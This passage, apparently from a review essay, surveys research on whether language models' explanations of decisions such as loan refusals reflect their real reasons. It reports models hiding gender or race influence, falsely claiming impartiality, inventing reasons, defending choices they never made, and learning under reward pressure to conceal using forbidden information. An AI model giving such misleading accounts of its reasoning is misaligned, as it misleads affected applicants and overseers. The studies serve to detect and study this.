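Swapping the genders changed which decision the models supported in 8.1% of cases on average, ranging from 5.6% to 9.9% across seven models. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because most went in the same direction. In 98.5% of the cases where Qwen3-14B changed its decision, it supported the woman's proposal both times. The preference was much smaller across all the paired cases, with the models supporting women's proposals 52% to 55% of the time.

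When the decision flipped, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max always reported "no influence" in at least one of the two answers. Two smaller Qwen models did so in over 96% of flips and GLM4-9B in 77%. The two Llama models did so in only 5% and 7%, because they usually chose "indirect influence". A model that chose "indirect influence" in every case would score just as well, so these low rates don't show that the Llama models are more honest. Acknowledging an influence is informative only if the model does it more often when the influence is real.

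Asking about gender could have caused the flips by drawing attention to it. Liu and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-Max by asking only for a decision. The share of decisions that flipped after a swap rose from 5.6% to 7.4%, so the question had not caused the flips in that model.

### Labels and puzzles

Developers train models to avoid discrimination, and a prompt that names a person's race may resemble the prompts used in that training. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested whether models are less fair when the prompt gives the same information indirectly. They gave models 100 moral dilemmas. The direct version stated each person's gender and race or religion. In the indirect version, the model had to work these out from a logic puzzle with exactly one solution.

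The researchers compared both versions with one that gave no demographic information. Across 13 models, hiding the labels added 4.4 percentage points to the rate of switching to an option that harmed the person, but only 0.9 points to the rate of switching to one that helped them. The models nearly always solved the puzzle correctly, so they weren't simply mistaken about who was involved.

Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance", meaning that a model is fair when a prompt looks like a fairness test. The evidence for that interpretation is stronger for some models than for others. Solving a puzzle also requires extra reasoning, and in a control experiment this accounted for more of the shift in smaller open models than the missing label did. The missing label did cause the shift in frontier models, but it was a smaller shift. GPT-4o and two other models shifted the other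 way, becoming slightly more favourable without labels.

An auditor who only swaps the words "man" and "woman" on a form could underestimate how much the model responds to names, colleges and life histories that suggest gender. When a form implies gender only through such details, the model's reasons are also harder to check, because the auditor can't search them for an attribute that neither the form nor the model names.

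### Reasoning that carries the bias

A training experiment from 2025 suggests that written reasoning can be more than decoration added to a decision the model reached some other way. Researchers took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and rewarded it for approving every Canadian loan applicant and refusing every American. It learned to follow this rule in about 99.5% of new cases. Its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor, although 43.9% of responses mentioned it, mostly when summarising the application.

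In one pair, a 65-year-old administrator's expenses exceeded his income by about $1,100 a year. The model approved the loan for the Canadian version, writing that the deficit was small, but refused it for the American version, treating the same deficit as a high risk.

The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning word for word and had the model produce only the final recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had written new reasoning, nearly all should have flipped. The nationality therefore affected the recommendation mostly through the written reasoning, by making the model describe the same finances more or less favourably.

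So a rationalisation can itself help cause the decision. "The deficit is too risky" led to the refusal in the sense that the model would probably have approved the loan if the text had been more favourable. But it is a bad explanation to give the American applicant, because it implies that anyone with his finances would have been refused. The full explanation is that his nationality led the model to write an unfavourable assessment, which led it to refuse.

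The 85% figure may be high because the reasoning texts that were kept often gave away the answer. Many end with a sentence such as "the applicant may have difficulty making payments", which almost states the recommendation. When the researchers let the model continue the old reasoning, 75% of recommendations stayed the same, but when they deleted the second half and let the model write a new one, only about 37% did. The experiment shows that the text influenced the recommendation, but it does not rule out that the model had already settled on an answer from the nationality before writing anything, then used its own text as a record of that answer.

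Bias can also enter through how much a model reasons. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied numerical estimates that models tend to skew towards their own values. Most models wrote more, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. Each step could be sensible even though the decision to keep going favoured one answer, as a person might recheck only the sums whose results she dislikes.

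A reader who looks only for prejudiced statements will therefore miss a lot of bias. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified more than 27,000 reasoning texts and found that explicit gender bias was only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers. The texts were about equally coherent whatever kind of answer they led to. A reader is much more likely to notice bias when comparing two texts, because she can see the same deficit called minor in one and serious in the other.

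### Supplying what the model says is missing

An experimenter can also change the attribute named in the model's stated reason. If a lender's model writes that it refused someone because the form gave no employer, the lender can add an employer and run the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this on small open models that had to choose between candidate answers to factual questions, using a short profile of each candidate. The models' stated reason for rejecting a candidate was often that its profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact and compared the effect with that of adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

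When three models chose among four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did, which is some evidence that the stated reason mattered. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models or with six candidates. The most reliable finding was that the irrelevant sentence had more effect on the candidate the model had named than on one it had never mentioned, even though that sentence supplied nothing the model had asked for.

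Some of the reasons could be shown to be false without an experiment, whatever had caused the choice, because they misdescribed the input. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific gap, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

### Blinding the model

Karvonen and Marks found that telling the model to ignore race and sex stopped working in realistic settings. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with the same models' "blind" answers, given when the prompt left out race and gender. They used 65 scenarios, such as loan applications and promotions, and measured the log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no". The table shows the average distance from the blind answer.

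| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 1.34 means the odds of "yes" were nearly four times higher or lower than in the blind answer, though this doesn't necessarily change the answer. Every instruction moved the models further from the answers they would have given without the information. The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, so they could have looked successful to someone who checked only group averages.

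Although a person can't forget an applicant's race on request, a developer can run a second copy of a model that never receives this information. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. The models often redacted these prompts badly, and 78% of Qwen's still contained gendered pronouns. The researchers therefore supplied properly redacted prompts and showed the models the copy's answers. The models mostly adopted those answers, and the significant differences between groups disappeared.

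This procedure also leaves a record that anyone can read, showing the redacted prompt and whether the model departed from the copy's answer. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and another person, and the copy didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" biased. The gap shows that the user's identity still influenced the model's answer when an unbiased one was available, but it doesn't show that the model knew this.

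Blinding requires an extra run of the model, and it removes only what someone remembers to redact. With the applicant's race redacted, the application may still list a degree from Morehouse or Howard, which suggests that the applicant is Black. Deleting the college would also delete a qualification.

Karvonen and Marks's remedy can reduce the effect of such proxies, but it requires access to the network's internal activations. Using simple invented scenarios, they found the direction in which the average activations differ between Black and white people, then moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint along it. If the averages were 3 and 1, everyone would be set to 2. They did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers hadn't used colleges to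 find the direction. This is their best evidence that the models were using colleges as a sign of race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 3.7 points for the worst affected.

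## Experiments that ask a language model to justify a decision or restrict its wording

In the experiments that swap an attribute, the same language model makes the decision and explains it. A language model can also explain a decision it didn't make. For example, a lender may score applications with an ordinary model and use a language model only to write the letters that give applicants the reasons. The language model receives the application, the outcome and a request for reasons, and writes text that fits them. The real basis of the decision can shape the letter only if someone includes it in the prompt. Otherwise, the model can still write a convincing letter by imitating letters in its training text.

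The experiments differ in how they change the prompt. In some, the prompt states the outcome and the model only has to justify it. In others, the prompt discloses or withholds the applicant's sex, race or age. A third group adds an instruction about bias or wording.

Leaving race or sex out of an explanation conceals something only if that attribute affected the model's answer, so counting omissions alone can't show concealment. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead compares how much changing a concept in a question alters the model's answer with how much influence the model's explanations attribute to that concept. On one question about social stereotypes, people's genders and social identities had large effects on GPT-4o's answers (at least 0.51), but its explanations never cited either as an influence.

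### Reasons for a choice that had none

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied choices that came from a random draw. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". A language model's state depends on the text so far, which was identical in every run, so any secret choice would have been the same each time. When Shkolnikov asked the models which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

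Shkolnikov then let random sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation. The models stood by that option about 99% of the time, and their explanations supported it. The models' probabilities may explain why some options come up more often than others, but not why one run produced an 8 and another a 3. In a control, the prompt supplied a choice and a reason for it, and the models repeated that reason. They could therefore report a reason that was in the text, but they also gave reasons for randomly sampled choices that had none.

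Experimenters can also plant a cause and see whether the model cites it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a hint into a model's reasoning so that it leaves out an expected name. Without the hint, Einstein appeared in about 99% of answers to a question about the twentieth century. One fabricated explanation for leaving him out was that he had done most of his work before then.

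Some models will defend a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models pick the better of two chatbot replies and give reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first praised a reply for steering the conversation towards practical steps, then criticised the same reply for going off on a tangent.

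The models' earlier reasons were still in the conversation, which made the false claim easy to spot. When Wu let the models give only a bare choice at first, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still objected almost every time. A lender that records only "refused" and asks for reasons months later leaves the model with just as little to check. (People did worse than most of the models. In a similar test with 50 human raters, they noticed only 9% of the swaps.)

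### Justifying a fixed outcome

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked models to defend wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions. They instructed the models to convince the audience that the answer was definitely correct and not to acknowledge that any other answer was possible. Human raters scored how convincing each wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, both before and after reading the explanation.

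| Model that wrote the explanation | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The "before" scores differ by up to 0.78, which is more than any of the explanations added. They should have been about equal, because the raters were judging the same answers and had not yet read any explanation.

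Ajwani and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to look for persuasive techniques. It found selective evidence in 67% to 79% of the explanations for common-sense questions. In a second task, models had to defend a wrong label for the relation between two sentences, and over 90% of those explanations reframed the question. For example, the sentence "Pebbles are being thrown into a body of water by two boys" follows from a longer description of the same scene, but GPT-4 argued that the relation was "neutral" because the shorter sentence left out the boys' clothes. The researchers had asked the models for one-sided arguments, so these figures don't measure how often models argue like this unprompted.

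The researchers chose wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones. They avoided sentence pairs whose wrong label flatly contradicted the facts, because they found such labels almost impossible to defend. A borderline loan application is more like the cases they kept, since two missed payments can support a refusal and a steady job can support an approval.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* tested five models with prompts that stated a decision in hiring, medical triage, credit or law, such as a refused loan, and asked the model to explain it. The same model then had to justify the opposite decision about the same person. The models supplied both justifications in all but four cases, which were lost to technical errors. A fluent justification of a refusal is therefore no evidence that the applicant deserved to be refused. The models had made neither decision,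 so if they left out race, they weren't concealing their own reasons. But if a lender presented such a text as its account of how it had reached a decision, the text would be a rationalisation.

The study's main question was whether people from different groups get different explanations. It compared 400 pairs of prompts that varied only the person's name or demographic description, and reported significant differences on all eight of its measures. This result is much weaker than it looks. For a measure $m$ and explanations $e_A$ and $e_B$, the study computed

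$$\Delta_m=|m(e_A)-m(e_B)|$$

and tested whether the typical value was above zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, so any variation between two texts pushes it above zero. Two white men with different names might also get explanations of different lengths, and the study had no such pairs for comparison.

The signed differences are more informative, because random variation tends to cancel out. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained about 1.6 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. The religious comparison used only 40 pairs. Just four of the 25 signed comparisons were significant.

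### Disclosing or withholding a protected attribute

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, knew more about the basis for the decisions because they had trained the models that made them. They used data on German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law applicants, and withheld protected attributes such as sex, age and race from those models. They sampled 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset. Five language models turned each person's three largest SHAP scores into a letter. One version of the prompt disclosed the protected attributes, another withheld them, and a third replaced one with a false value.

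When the prompt included the attributes, the average letter mentioned between 1.1% and 6.8% of them, depending on the language model. Outside the student data, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers that the attributes had not affected the decision. The predictive models had never received the attributes, so the letters correctly omitted them as reasons, though an auditor could mistake the omission for a cover-up.

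The misleading letters were all among those that mentioned an attribute. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 28% of its letters to students in poor health and 2% of its letters to other students. Nearly half of the letters that mentioned health contained the claim that it affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health.

In 38% of its letters to non-white law applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race had played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. The letters were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer covered 10.7% of the applicant's other details, compared with 23.6% for those without. The disclaimer was also true only in the narrow sense that the decision model had no input for race. Such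 a model can still rely on proxies for race, and the disclaimer may discourage applicants from asking about them.

An attribute that played no direct part in the decision could still change the wording of the letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues scored tone from −1 to 1 by counting positive and negative words. GPT-4.1's letters averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and the girls' average fell to 0.36 when the prompt called them boys. The letters didn't mention sex, so this small influence was hidden.

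Some models also invented reasons. For a third of the students, all three of the largest SHAP scores counted in their favour, so the list in the prompt contained nothing to explain the bad outcome. Two models from Mistral then presented strengths as weaknesses, in one case telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o-mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few. Across all the letters, 86% of the errors about whether a feature helped or hurt presented a favourable feature as a reason for the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 71.2%. (These figures measure agreement with SHAP, which is itself only one way to describe the predictive model.)

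Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences that the labels had caused. All but the two most expensive models still showed significant differences between groups. Withholding the attributes also did not stop the invented reasons, and GPT-4o-mini made up details about employees more often, in 20 of 38 cases instead of 6.

### Claims of impartiality

A model's justification may omit an attribute or even claim that the model ignored it. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, could check such claims because they assigned the attribute at random. Their models played a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. Each model was shown one chip and another participant's report of the colour of a second, and had to judge which urn the chips came from. It also had to estimate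 the probability that the participant would report truthfully, and briefly justify that estimate. A probability of 0.5 means that the report carries no information.

The chips and reports were the same whatever the description of the participant. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, chose exactly 0.5 for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. In the remaining cases it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. The average trust was therefore

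$$0.46\times0.5+0.54\times0.85\approx0.69$$

for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones, when reports were in fact true 80% of the time. The pattern wasn't universal. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and a larger OpenAI model discarded those from white participants more often at low reasoning effort.

In some justifications for discarding a report, the model stated that the participant's race and age "are not used in the assessment". That can't be true of every session, because changing only the description changed how often the model discarded the report. The most common justification was that the model had no track record for the participant. It had no track record for any participant, so this can't explain why it treated Black and white participants differently.

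Whether a justification mentioned a protected identity depended on the exact word in the prompt. When a model discarded a report from a "Black" participant, its justification mentioned the identity 65% of the time. For an "Indigenous" participant, the rate was only 3%, even though GPT-5.6 Luna discarded 67% of reports from Indigenous participants. In Spanish, the justifications mentioned the identity 70% of the time when the prompt used "afrodescendiente", but never when it used "negro". An auditor who searched the justifications for identity terms would find some groups and miss others, whether or not the models had treated them differently.

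Arnold and colleagues then tried a warning that the participant's reports "are not always accurate". At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna had discarded 34% of reports from Black participants and 13% from white ones. The warning raised these figures to 72% and 37%, so the gap grew from 21 to 35 percentage points. An instruction to treat the description as irrelevant led the model to discard 63% to 93% of reports in every group, including participants with no description. But when the researchers scored the models' trust over twelve rounds and showed them whether each report had been true, the gap between Black and white participants almost disappeared in four of the five configurations tested.

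### Instructions against bias and the reason "Other"

Developers have for some time tried to reduce discrimination by adding instructions to prompts. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) tested prompts that told the model, for example, that considering protected characteristics was illegal, or that the demographic details were included because of a technical quirk. More recent work has examined how such instructions affect the reasons models give.

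In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. One version kept the applicant's own neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. The other kept the applicant's finances the same but substituted a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same urban area. The models had to approve or refuse the loan and choose their reasons for a refusal from the nine standard codes that American lenders report.

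The neighbourhood clearly affected some of the models' answers. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the matched versions with white neighbourhoods. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave "Other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% of the time for the white one.

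Telling the models to be fair and obey the law on equal credit widened the range of cases in which they gave "Other" as a reason more often for minority neighbourhoods. The researchers made 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, state and minority group. "Other" was significantly more frequent for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of these without the instruction and in 35 with it. In Illinois, the instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of "Other" for Black neighbourhoods from 61.1% to 68.1% and lowered it for the comparison neighbourhoods from 46.2% to 41.7%. The model also gave fewer of the specific reasons.

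Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models may respond to fairness instructions by becoming less specific. This would be a serious side effect, because an applicant can't dispute "Other" or act on it. But none of the nine codes, which include debt, credit history and collateral, mentions the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood was the deciding factor, "Other" was the only truthful choice. The counts alone can't show whether the models became vaguer or chose the most accurate code available.

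The code for credit history is easier to judge, because the applications contained no credit history. A finance-trained version of Llama cited that code anyway, in 52.6% of refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched white ones. Llama-3.1-8B began to cite it more often for minority neighbourhoods after the researchers told the model that neighbourhood demographics must not influence its decision or reasons. The instruction cut the model's average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, so someone who checked only the decisions would have concluded that it worked.

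These results may not apply to the larger models that lenders are more likely to use. The researchers also used a different prompt format from the one used to train the models, which may have changed how strongly the instructions affected the models' output.

A smaller gap between groups can itself be a sign of emptier explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* measured how much a model's explanation $e$ differed from its justification $e'$ of the opposite decision:

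$$1-\cos\big(\text{embed}(e),\,\text{embed}(e')\big),$$

where "embed" turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is close to zero if the two texts are nearly the same. Telling two models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equal detail, reduced the gap between groups on this score by 78% to 95%. The explanations may have come to reflect the decision equally well for everyone, or they may all have become generic. "After careful review, we found that your application did not meet our criteria" needs only a small edit to announce an approval.

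### Forbidding particular words

A lender could ban words such as "race", "woman" or "pregnant" from its model's explanations. There is little direct evidence of how such a ban affects a language model's explanations of its decisions, and the closest experiments concern highlighted words instead of written reasons. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), researchers trained classifiers to place little attention weight on gendered words while still relying on gender. These classifiers were about as accurate as the original ones, at 96%. People who saw the original highlights thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions, while those who saw the manipulated highlights thought it had influenced none. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes a simpler method, which takes an honest explanation and marks every word on a chosen list as irrelevant.

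If a model writes its explanation after the decision, a ban on mentioning an attribute can't change the decision. The ban removes the attribute from the explanation whether or not it mattered, so a reader learns nothing from its absence. A ban that applies to reasoning written before the decision could change the outcome. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that asking three models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices in a housing experiment. Restricting the words in that rationale might also change choices, but this result doesn't show in which direction.

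Giving a model a redacted version of a text also doesn't undo the effect of having read the original. Christian and Mazor added a version of each scenario without race or gender to the conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The average differences between groups were no longer significant, but individual answers were further from those of a model that had never seen the information than they were with no intervention. The distance in log-odds nearly tripled for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 3.81, and nearly doubled for GPT-4.1, to 7.25.

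### Training that rewards the right wording

Training can discourage a model from mentioning something even when the prompt doesn't forbid it. Developers often use a reward model to score responses and decide which to reinforce. The reward model receives only the text, so it can penalise a model for admitting that it broke a rule but not for breaking the rule without saying so.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) included the solution to a maths problem in the prompt and told the model not to use it. To see whether the model used it anyway, they replaced it with the solution to an unrelated problem. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the real solution, but the share of responses that acknowledged using a solution differed by only 1.6 points. The reward model gave correct answers lower scores when they admitted using the solution.

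This pressure had its clearest effect in a second task, in which the model filled a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" and had to avoid stereotypes about professions. Naming the profession raised the share of stereotyped answers by 7.6 percentage points before selection, and by 20.9 points when the researchers chose the best of 16 responses by reward score. The share of responses that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. A lender would create the same kind of pressure if it trained its model to write only letters its lawyers liked.

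Ferreira and colleagues reduced the number of misleading explanations by giving the reward model evidence of whether the answer changed when they removed the solution or the profession from the prompt. They had used the same control to detect these explanations. The reward model could then penalise a response that had relied on either without disclosing it. The method requires someone to know in advance which part of the prompt to remove.

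## Tests of whether stated reasons predict what a model will do

A stated reason usually implies something about other cases. If a lender's language model refuses an applicant and cites two missed payments, a reader will expect it to approve a similar applicant who has missed none. Researchers can test this by submitting the second application. They can repeat the test on thousands of pairs and count how often an observer who has read the explanation correctly predicts the second decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* rests on the principle that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Experiments with hints only catch failures, whereas a prediction test also measures what an explanation gets right. Hint experiments also reveal less as newer models stop following hints.

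### Early tests

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output for new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, to isolate the explanations' effect. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them predict the model's output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed, but they predicted its output on new examples only slightly better than by guessing. The explanations didn't help them do this, even when the model was linear.

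Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether the explanations language models write for their own answers predict their answers to related questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader. They measured each explanation's precision, the share of such expectations that turn out right. Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, and more plausible explanations were not more precise.

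Chen and colleagues also made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect at least some rationalisations. But precision doesn't account for how often a reader would guess the answers without an explanation. A precision of 80% is unimpressive if the reader would have guessed 78% of them anyway.

### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* corrects for this with a score called normalised simulatability gain. If an observer's accuracy is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the score is

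$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, which gives a score of 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means observers predict better without them.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six concern heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and a bank's marketing campaign. In these six, the two people in each pair differ in at most two features. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Eighteen models gave a decision and an explanation for the first case in each pair. Five language models, acting as observers, then predicted the decision on the second case. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five observers were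 wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers call the explanations in the last column "highly misleading", but some of those observers would have been wrong anyway, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

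Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining error. An observer who always predicted Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would score 91%, far above the 34.9% achieved with its explanations.

Explanations helped observers in large part by making them less likely to predict a change that didn't happen. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer sound well supported. Stronger observers also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, still below Gemini's accuracy without explanations.

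The researchers then checked which features were involved when an explanation misled every observer. On income prediction, an explanation was about 1.4 or 1.6 times as likely to do this (the paper gives both figures) if the two people differed in education, and about 1.3 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. Protected attributes were therefore not the main source of misleading explanations, but models may still fail to disclose them when they matter. If race rarely changes a model's income prediction, observers will rarely be wrong because of it, even if the model never mentions race.

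The explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. All the Gemma 3 models had negative scores on the dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, on the grounds that a car should not actively redirect harm towards pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve and kill the men.

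A model following a principle of inaction would give the same answer both times. Each model answered each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance, and we can't tell how often gender determines the answer. But the difference is in the same direction as in the hiring and loan experiments, where models usually favoured women.

### Explanations from a different model

To test whether any sensible explanation would help an observer, whichever model wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. They used only the three best models in each family. The normalised gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by between 1.7 percentage points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 (GPT-5), and the difference was statistically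 significant in each.

One pair of cases shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her tenure of less than three years, while Sonnet 4.5's emphasized her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. The employee in the second case had a higher degree and longer tenure. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both answers correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they saw the other model's explanation instead.

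The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The result shows that a model's explanation contains some information specific to that model, but the advantage is small. If observers start out right about 72% of the time, 4.3 points of normalised gain is about 1.2 points of accuracy, or one more correct prediction in every 80 or so. Observers got around nine-tenths of the benefit from explanations written by a different model, which had no access to the internals of the model they were predicting.

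A model could also have this advantage without observing its own computation. GPT-5.2 may have learned from its training text that new employees often leave, and this could shape both its prediction and the reasons it gives. A second copy without access to the first copy's decision might well have stressed the same factor. The comparison doesn't distinguish this from introspection, but it does show that rereading written reasoning isn't the whole explanation, because the Gemma models had no written reasoning to reread.

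Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with questions about short passages of text. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about the first question raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for a justification written after the answer. Llama-3-8B's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other models' answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

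The same study found that fluent writing can make an explanation less useful. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence from the passage added 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence in smoother prose, the gain was about 2 points.

A model's step-by-step reasoning isn't always a better guide to its behavior than a shorter explanation. For the Qwen models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations averaging 135 words helped observers predict the models' behavior more than the raw reasoning, which averaged 722 words.

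### Human observers

All these observers were language models, but the readers of a lender's letter are people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Language models given similar tasks gained about 15 to 30 percentage points in accuracy, and the weaker model gained more. On the volunteers' questions, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, so language models are poor substitutes for human readers.

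The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the next question. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that turned out to be irrelevant. An applicant who reads a model's explanation may likewise become much more confident that she understands the model without getting any better at predicting what it will do.

### Stated reasons and inferred priorities

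In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) inferred models' priorities from their choices and compared them with the reasons the models gave. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two options described by four attributes. For example, two drugs might each be rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. For each choice, the models also named the attribute that had mattered most.

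For each model, setting and topic, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the choices. If $p$ is the probability of choosing option A and $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute $f$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution to the choice. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.2 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 1.5 and 2.4. Safety is then the main reason for choosing A according to the regression, although one level of efficacy counts for more than one level of safety.

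The regressions predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the regression's main reason only 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. The stated and inferred reasons differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were most similar, compared with 11% in the quarter where one reason clearly dominated.

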